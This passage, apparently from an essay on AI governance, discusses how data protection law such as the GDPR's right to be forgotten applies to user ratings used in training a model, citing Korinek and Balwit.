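Data protection law gives people some control over their own influence on a model. Korinek and Balwit cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which includes a right to be forgotten, as an example of society protecting certain interests through rights while leaving other questions open. A may be able to have her ratings erased, but it is unsettled when a developer would then have to retrain the model. B has no right to have A's ratings removed, even if they changed her assistant.
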